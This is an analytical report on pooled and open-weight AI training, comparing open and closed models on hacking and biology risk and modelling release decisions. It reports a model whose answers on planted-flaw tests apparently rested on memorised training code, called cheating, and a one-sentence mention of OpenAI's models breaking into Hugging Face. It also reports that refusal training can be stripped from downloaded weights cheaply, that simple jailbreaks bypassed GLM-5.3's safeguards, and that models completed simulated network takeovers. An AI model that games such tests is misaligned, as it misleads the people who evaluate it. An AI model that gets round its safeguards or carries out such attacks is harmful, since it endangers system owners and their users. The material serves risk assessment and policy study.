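LeCun, the AI Alliance's chief science adviser, does not think open weights are enough. "Most of the world downloads the result," he says in the Alliance's *Project Tapestry*. "Almost no one shapes the process." Through Project Tapestry, the Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants institutions in many countries to train one model together while each keeps its own data. LeCun told the United Nations that he had earlier tried, without much success, to persuade Meta's leadership to play a major part in such a project.

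The method is a larger version of one that phone makers use. In Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, the example is a phone learning to recognise its owner's face. The phone receives a model, trains it on photographs that never leave the device, and sends back only the changes to the model. Tapestry would do the same with a few large computing sites instead of millions of phones:

1. A coordinator sends every site a copy of the shared weights.
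2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site works out how much every weight has changed and returns the changes.
4. The coordinator averages the changes and adds the average to the shared weights.
5. The sites receive the new weights and begin again.

If w is a shared weight, R the number of sites and wᵣ the value of that weight at site r after local training, the new shared value is

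w + (1/R) × [(w₁ − w) + (w₂ − w) + … + (w_R − w)].

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Training on Indian texts moves it to 0.56, and training on Australian texts moves it to 0.52. The average change is 0.04, so the new shared value is 0.54. The coordinator does this for every weight, and the merged model learns something from both collections although neither site has access to the other's texts.

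Averaging works while the copies are fairly similar. If the sites train separately for too long, their copies can develop different ways of solving the same problem, and averaging two good solutions may produce a bad one. Keeping the data at each site does not guarantee privacy, because a model can memorise some of its training text and later repeat it. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* reports that Wampler, who leads much of Tapestry's engineering, named this as one of the hard problems.

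### The bandwidth problem

The sites must exchange a lot of data. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending it one way takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than five hours at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives as a typical consumer upload speed.

In ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds and the exchange takes 1,120, the chips spend over 99% of their time waiting. The remedy is to exchange less often. After 500 steps a site has computed for 5,000 seconds, and the same exchange adds

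1,120 / 5,000 ≈ 22%.

If the site can't send and receive at the same time, the extra time doubles to about 45%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that sites could train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If the pattern continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre to reach the same result.

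Tapestry's first trial suggests that long gaps between merges can be much more harmful. Teams in India, Australia and the United States reported in September 2026 that halving the number of merges without changing the total amount of training made the result about a third worse. This was a small trial with unequal sites, so it doesn't refute the earlier research, but it tested the arrangement LeCun proposes, in which the partners have different data and machines. If the sites in the example had to merge every 250 steps, the exchange would add 45% instead of 22%.

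Engineers can also reduce the amount of data participants send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. The program divides the changes to the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The program keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next round, so small changes that repeatedly go in the same direction are eventually sent. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

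Similar methods can reduce the bandwidth needed to train a model across large data centres. Ordinary training of a model with 5 billion weights across two data centres, with steps of one second, needs a connection of 183 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. The method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) needs 3 gigabits per second, or 0.75 with compressed updates. Bandwidth is still a serious cost, but it no longer rules out pooled training of large models.

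### Pooled runs and the frontier

Computing power is now the greater obstacle. The table compares three pooled models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. The number of operations is estimated with the usual formula, 6 × weights × tokens. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Exam score |
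|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled, approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Pooled, approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Pooled, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 | One company | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B was a large advance for pooled training. It matched Llama 2 on this exam with fewer operations, although it appeared almost three years later, when developers had better data and methods. Consilience, which was still in training, did no better than guessing. On harder tests of multi-step reasoning, the chat version of Covenant-72B beat Llama 2's in mathematics but trailed K2, another conventionally trained model, on several of the other tests. None of these models is close to the best models of 2026.

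In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap may be smaller for other companies. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is at most about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B. But Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms, which companies can keep secret from a pooled project.

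Pooled runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the participants would have to find so many chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on the spare capacity of people's computers. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly 40 times as many as Covenant-72B needed but too few for a frontier run. The Bitcoin network, with some $30 billion of equipment, shows that a decentralised project can attract far more hardware when it pays participants well.

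National programmes are also small beside the largest companies. India's BharatGen project is a leading member of Tapestry. India had about 38,000 high-end AI chips in September 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. That December, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's New Carlisle site alone had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. A dozen countries with India's resources could match that site only if each gave Tapestry all its chips.

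### Who controls a pooled model

A pooled training run can have many participants but few decision-makers. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without permission, and at least 70 participants did over its course. But Lidin and colleagues expected each to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An automatic validator chose at most 20 contributors for each round, largely by measuring whether their changes improved the model's predictions. Some check is necessary because useless or malicious changes could damage the shared model, but whoever designs it decides what counts as an improvement. Lidin and colleagues published the finished weights, so anyone developing a later version can use a different standard.

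Another project let people join training with home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven parts and gave each machine only one part. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained it at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional data centre. The design is meant to prevent any participant from holding the complete weights, so that the group can charge for the model and share the proceeds. Such a model would have many owners but would not be open-weight, so outsiders could not freely inspect it or take a copy to use independently. Pluralis Research, the company behind the project, ran the single gatekeeper that admitted machines, and it also hosted the services that saved the model's progress.

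Tapestry's founders have thought about this danger. At the project's first workshop, in Paris in May 2026, the engineer Christopher Nguyễn proposed a shared base model from which every partner could make its own version and keep it, whatever the others later decided. He called the principle "anti-capture", according to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Wampler suggested recording every contribution so that reviewers could examine it and undo it if necessary. The right to leave with a working model is a protection that customers of a closed model don't have, but partners who left would still need enough chips to keep their version up to date.

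Tapestry's engineers also plan to use an existing open-weight model as the shared base and switch to their own when they have enough computing power and data, according to the project's technical website. They hope to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, and a frontier-scale effort would begin in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if they can raise the money. Until they switch, the company that trained the original model will have made the most important choices about the base, such as what data to train it on.

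The September trial raised two further doubts about equal influence. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and took in only a couple of the Australian site's updates. In a worldwide project, the richest sites might similarly learn little from the poorest, whose languages and culture LeCun particularly wants to include. The trial also found that further training on texts from a particular culture changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This negative result is important because LeCun's remedy for bias depends on people being able to adapt a shared model to their own values, though other training methods may work better.

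Some pooled training isn't intended to spread control. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, three nuclear weapons laboratories that all work for the American government, have trained one model on computers in three places without moving their data, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). Their later experiments used Meta's open-weight Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and the available software at first had trouble transferring files of that size, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2026). A single company could also use these methods to join its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a run needing 10 gigawatts of electricity over a dozen sites. The developer's board would still control the model, even with the hardware thousands of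 kilometres apart.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across one company's network of large sites from training pooled among many small participants, which regulators would find harder to supervise. Regulators have little reason to monitor pooled runs at their present size, but that would change as the runs grew.

If somebody else paid for the computers, more developers could train models independently, which could spread control without pooled training. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that engineers have begun training a model with roughly a trillion weights on the European Union's public supercomputers. In the United States, the Marin project launched a model with 535 billion weights in September 2026 and is developing it in public, sharing its code, experiments and training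 logs. The model uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as training Covenant-72B took.

Marin lets outsiders see how a large model is made, which few open-weight developers do. But according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), it could start this run only because a foundation belonging to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing power. Anyone can study the result, but a larger successor may depend on another donation.

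## Open weights in the hands of attackers and defenders

A criminal can download an open-weight model as easily as a university can. How much harm this does depends on what the criminal could have done without the model, and on whether the people under attack can use similar models to protect themselves. The evidence is best for hacking, because researchers can safely build computer networks for an AI to attack. There is much less evidence for biological weapons.

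### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses the model and for what, as well as the power to correct or recall it. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's computers, where a second program can block dangerous requests and staff can suspend the accounts of people who misuse the model. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities therefore creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

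Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one safeguard that still works in a downloaded copy. But this training is stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the weights can remove it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that this costs about $1,200 for one recent model.

A model's refusals can fail even when nobody has removed them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a criminal purpose, but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on a program. GLM-5.2 had apparently learned to recognise malicious wording better than it recognised harmful tasks. It is hard for any developer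 to separate malicious tasks from legitimate ones, because security staff also write attacks to test their own systems.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay. But after Z.ai published the weights at the end of August, anyone could run a private copy without the screening and monitoring.

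### The gap between open and closed models

AISI measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the older closed model it matches. It gave models 70 short hacking problems, some easy enough for a data analyst and others suited to an expert with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a model five months older.

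In a longer test, GLM-5.2 had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller, since AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in a newsletter reposted by 4o4-ai, summarised research that put the gap at 5.7 months for an earlier model, GLM-5.

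Open models are also cheap to run. One attempt at the company network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if failures are partly due to chance, because a model that lacks the skill for step 12 will fail there every time.

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model gets points for each stage of an attack, up to running arbitrary code on the target. The table combines figures from UK AISI / CAISI and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

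| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into a complete attack | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the company network | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was far behind, but it took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if somebody gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no alarms, so success there is only weak evidence that it could do the same to a well-run bank. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

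To measure what the models could do, the institutes had switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, which are on in the versions sold to customers. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one, and the gap in the table overstates the protection the lag provides.

An American official alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude, and The Decoder suggests that this is why the model was weak at hacking. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. If this is right, closed developers' safeguards also limit the hacking ability of models that copy theirs, but only until the copying developers train for hacking directly. Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3, which practised finding flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new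 model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot has since released a newer model, which Lambert (2026) credits with "incredible benchmarks" in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it could build complete attacks on software by itself. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compares the two models.

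On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test of 100 tasks based on open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. One researcher left GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

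Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that Anthropic sells closed models and so stands to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The comparison of safeguards deserves the most caution, because Anthropic chose the techniques and designed Claude.

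The finding about GLM-5.3's ability has more outside support. In an assessment published 12 days earlier, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the news site 日本時事新聞. Z.ai also advertised high scores, though a developer has reasons to promote its own model.

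The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out 13 attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular saw closed models begin to make similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so its test suggests a longer lag between closed and open models than Anthropic's does.

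Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by comparison, but this would not work on a bank's private software. Closed models also use remembered code in this way. Memory explains the browser attack less well, since nobody had known about those flaws.

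By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of public attributions is fairly weak evidence, however. The developer of a closed model can search its records for misuse, but a private copy of GLM-5.3 sends no usage records to anyone, and investigators who find a break-in may be unable to tell which model, if any, the attackers used.

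Later that month, there were so many reports of critical software flaws that people in the industry spoke of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking began to materialise. But people often report flaws to get them repaired, so the number of reports does not measure the number of attacks, and closed models can find flaws too. The surge in reports is good evidence that AI is changing computer security, but it does not show how much of the change comes from open weights.

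### The marginal risk of one release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. Applied to the release of GLM-5.3, they look like this:

1. **Name the threat.** A criminal with little skill learns that a browser's maker has repaired a flaw, and uses GLM-5.3 to write an attack on people who have not yet updated.
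2. **Estimate the risk without the release.** Skilled attackers could already do this by themselves. An unskilled one could ask a closed model, which might refuse or lead to a suspended account, or try an older open model. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 never completed such an attack in the joint evaluation.
3. **List the existing defences.** Most browsers update themselves, and large companies monitor their networks.
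4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 12% of Anthropic's attempts, so it gave people an ability that earlier open models lacked. Nobody had tied it to a serious attack in its first month.
5. **Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.** Browser makers can run the same model on their own code before they publish it.
6. **State the assumptions.** Nobody knows how many criminals use GLM-5.3, or how soon another company would have published something as good.

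The marginal risk was probably well above zero for this threat, but probably close to zero for fraudulent e-mails, since older open models could already write those convincingly.

The uncertainty about when an equally good model would have appeared greatly affects any estimate of the harm. Suppose criminals would carry out 20 successful attacks a month without GLM-5.3 and 50 with it, a marginal risk of 30 attacks a month. If another company would have published an equal model three months later, Z.ai's decision added 90 attacks. If nobody else would have done so for years, it added many hundreds.

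Judging each release only by the risk it adds, its marginal risk, can miss a large cumulative increase. If each of ten releases makes attackers 10% more successful than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution modest, but attackers end up about 2.6 times as successful. Regulators who use marginal risk should also track the total increase in risk.

### Biological weapons

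The best experiment on biology found little danger from the AI of its time. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models or only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without.

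The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people finished that even twice as many successes in the AI group would not have been statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

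The result is also not direct evidence about later models. GLM-5.2 came out about a year after the trial began, and the safety organisation SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A better model might coach a novice through the manual work that defeated most participants, or that work might take practice that advice can't replace. Only another trial could settle this. Trained biologists matter too, since they need less help than novices and might use it more effectively.

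Tests of refusals are easier to run than laboratory trials, and their results are less reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biological tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI recorded only whether the model answered and how fully, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous. The tests show that the safeguards are weak, but not how much harm a person could do with the model's help.

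### The defenders' case

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself. A victim that runs a downloaded model need not send confidential records to an outside company, and no supplier can refuse a request to analyse hostile code because the request looks suspicious. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

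In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) gives more general reasons for optimism. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, which they can check before attackers see it. He thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, since skilled teams can already break into almost any organisation. He adds that criminals have had AI that can write deceptive messages for several years, and it has not transformed their work.

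Numbers favour the attacker in another way, because one remaining flaw may be enough. If a system has n serious flaws and defenders independently miss each with probability u, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − u)ⁿ.

If defenders have a 1% chance of missing each of 100 flaws, they will miss at least one 63% of the time. If better tools cut the chance of missing each flaw to 0.1%, that figure falls to about 10%. So AI could change the balance if it makes defenders extremely thorough, but a slight improvement does little for them. Saxe may be right about new software, which its makers can check first, but he is less likely to be right about old equipment that nobody maintains.

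His argument is also a stronger case for closed models than for open ones. He accepts that attackers can adapt open models to make them more useful for hacking, and that they avoid relying on closed models because the developers watch for misuse. He concludes that closed developers should make their models' best hacking abilities widely available and monitor their use, which would give defenders an "unfair advantage". He also wants more American open-weight models, largely because he thinks it would be risky for American companies to abandon that market.

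A stronger argument for open weights is that they let outsiders test a model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and any laboratory with enough chips can repeat its tests. To test American models with their safeguards off, CAISI needed versions that are not available to the public.

Defenders of open weights also point out that closed models are not secure. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the attack on Hugging Face did not involve open weights. The testing organisation Far.ai found hundreds of ways round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If thieves copied a closed model's weights, attackers would have a model that most defenders lacked. These are good reasons to demand better security from closed developers, but the two kinds of release still differ, because xAI and Google can repair their safeguards for every user, and OpenAI could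 stop its own models.

### When a few months are enough

If dangerous abilities appear in closed models first, their developers can give defenders access before everyone has it. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone has written a fix and they have installed it.

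Suppose finding a flaw and writing the repair take two months, and after that half of the remaining computers install it every h months. If open models catch up after G months, the share of computers still exposed is

(1/2)^((G − 2)/h).

| | Open models catch up after 5 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining computers update each month | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Half of the remaining computers update every six months | 71% | 50% |

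One of the two lags falls within AISI's newer range and the other within its older range. Losing three months of warning increases the exposed share of well-maintained computers eightfold. Neglected computers are at serious risk with either lag, and repairing them faster would do more good than delaying open models.

A repair can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals the flaw. In ExploitBench the model receives the repair along with the faulty program. As open models get better at this task, users will have less time to update safely once a repair is public. Z.ai's two weeks of testing could help it strengthen the model's safeguards, but most organisations need longer than that to find and repair flaws in their own software.

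The lag is least useful in biology. Companies can distribute a software patch worldwide in hours, but a new vaccine must go through development, trials and manufacturing. A five-month warning would be useful only if governments used it to put in place measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation and mask stockpiles, or to check who orders synthetic DNA.

### Amodei's position

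Dario Amodei has used biology to question the claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. In a July 2026 post published by Anthropic, he worried that people might use capable models to quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at best. He treats this as an open question and wants rigorous testing before release to settle it.

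Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States, and whether the weights are public makes no difference to that risk. His second concern is misuse. He agrees that open weights may make it more likely, but argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not stop criminals. Instead he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He admits that the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks even China might agree to them for biological weapons.

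This position is more moderate than his critics suggest, and the evidence supports it better than a ban. But it is not neutral between business models. A tester can give a closed model credit for safeguards that its developer will keep in place, but a careful tester has to assume that somebody will remove an open model's safeguards. Of two equally capable models, the closed one could therefore pass while the open one fails. That outcome would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models.

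### Making open models safer before release

A developer can test for the worst case by trying to make its own model dangerous. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. The test in effect measured marginal risk before release. Its result applies only to the training methods OpenAI tried, and an attacker who has downloaded the model has years to find better ones.

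Some companies sell or publish protective tools that users can add to a model after its release. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, screens text and images according to rules written in ordinary language. A bank could use it to stop customers from misusing its AI agent, but a criminal would leave it out.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did as well as usual on unrelated subjects and resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few dozen training steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

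Filtering requires the developer to find nearly all the dangerous texts among trillions of tokens. Amodei mentions another possibility, modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a related idea in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They confined what a small model learned about biology to particular weights, then deleted those weights. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an earlier method of making models forget. A developer might one day offer the complete model to approved laboratories and publish the version without those weights, although nobody knows whether the method works as well on a frontier model.

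Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model than dangerous knowledge of biology. Few people who download a model need it to know how to grow a virus, but many want it to write and repair software. To do that well, a model has to understand how programs fail, and the same understanding lets it attack them.

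## Many developers or few: races, mistakes and seizures of power

Z.ai alone decided when to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, and other developers of open-weight models do the same with theirs. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they have no shared standards for this decision. If one developer mistakes a dangerous model for a safe one and publishes it, the model is public even if every other developer would have kept it private. Having more developers can therefore increase the risk, even when all of them are careful.

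### When any developer can act alone

Suppose 20 developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If they face the same decision with three generations of models, the chance rises to about 70%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model an action has a true value V for the common good. Each of N people estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is negative and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that somebody acts is

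1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person then acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. The risk rises because the most optimistic person decides for everybody, even though the average estimate would usually be right. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting.

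In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought rabbits before him. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which is that the more people there are who can take a harmful step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the harm and take it. The curse is milder for closed AI models, because a developer can withdraw them, while published weights are as hard to recall as the rabbits were.

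The figure of 33% assumes that developers' mistakes are independent. If all 20 developers relied on the same safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a bad release would stay at 2%. Real developers use similar tests and hire from the same universities, so the true figure probably lies between 2% and 33%. But developers also differ in how careful they are, and one reckless developer with a 30% chance of error would add about as much risk as the other 19 combined.

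A developer that knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence. In one version of the model, a lone developer should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two developers and to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, stresses that the curse is therefore not a flaw in all collective action. But to make the correction, each developer must know roughly how many others face the same choice, and a company that expects to profit from a release has a motive not to make it.

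Voting works better. If five people with V at −1 follow the majority, the chance of a wrong action falls from 58% to 3%. However, the losers must accept the result, so voting is a form of central decision-making. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. For example, a vote among the leading AI companies would exclude researchers who had refused to build models like theirs.

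The main objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. An employee who reveals that an AI company has hidden a safety failure also acts alone, and silencing such people would make AI more dangerous. The curse is a good reason to decide jointly about irreversible releases, but a poor reason to conform in general.

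### When any body can refuse

The same arithmetic is a reason not to have too many gatekeepers. If 20 bodies must all approve a safe AI system and each wrongly refuses 2% of the time, at least one will block it about 33% of the time. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the other members support.

Suppose instead that 20 independent reviewers examine the system and it takes three objections to block it. The panel would then wrongly block a safe system only 0.7% of the time. If each reviewer recognises a dangerous system 98% of the time, the panel would almost never let one through. A licensing authority that used a panel like this could avoid most errors of both kinds, as long as the reviewers did their own tests, because reviewers who all read the same company report may all miss the same fault.

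### Trading safety for speed

Competition can also make each developer more likely to make mistakes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

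Suppose no team knows how able anybody is, itself included. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n).

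If the formula gives more than 1, they choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases. The higher μ is, the more winning depends on ability rather than on cutting corners on safety.

| What teams know | μ | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about ability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nothing about ability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
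| Only their own ability | 5 | 0.5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

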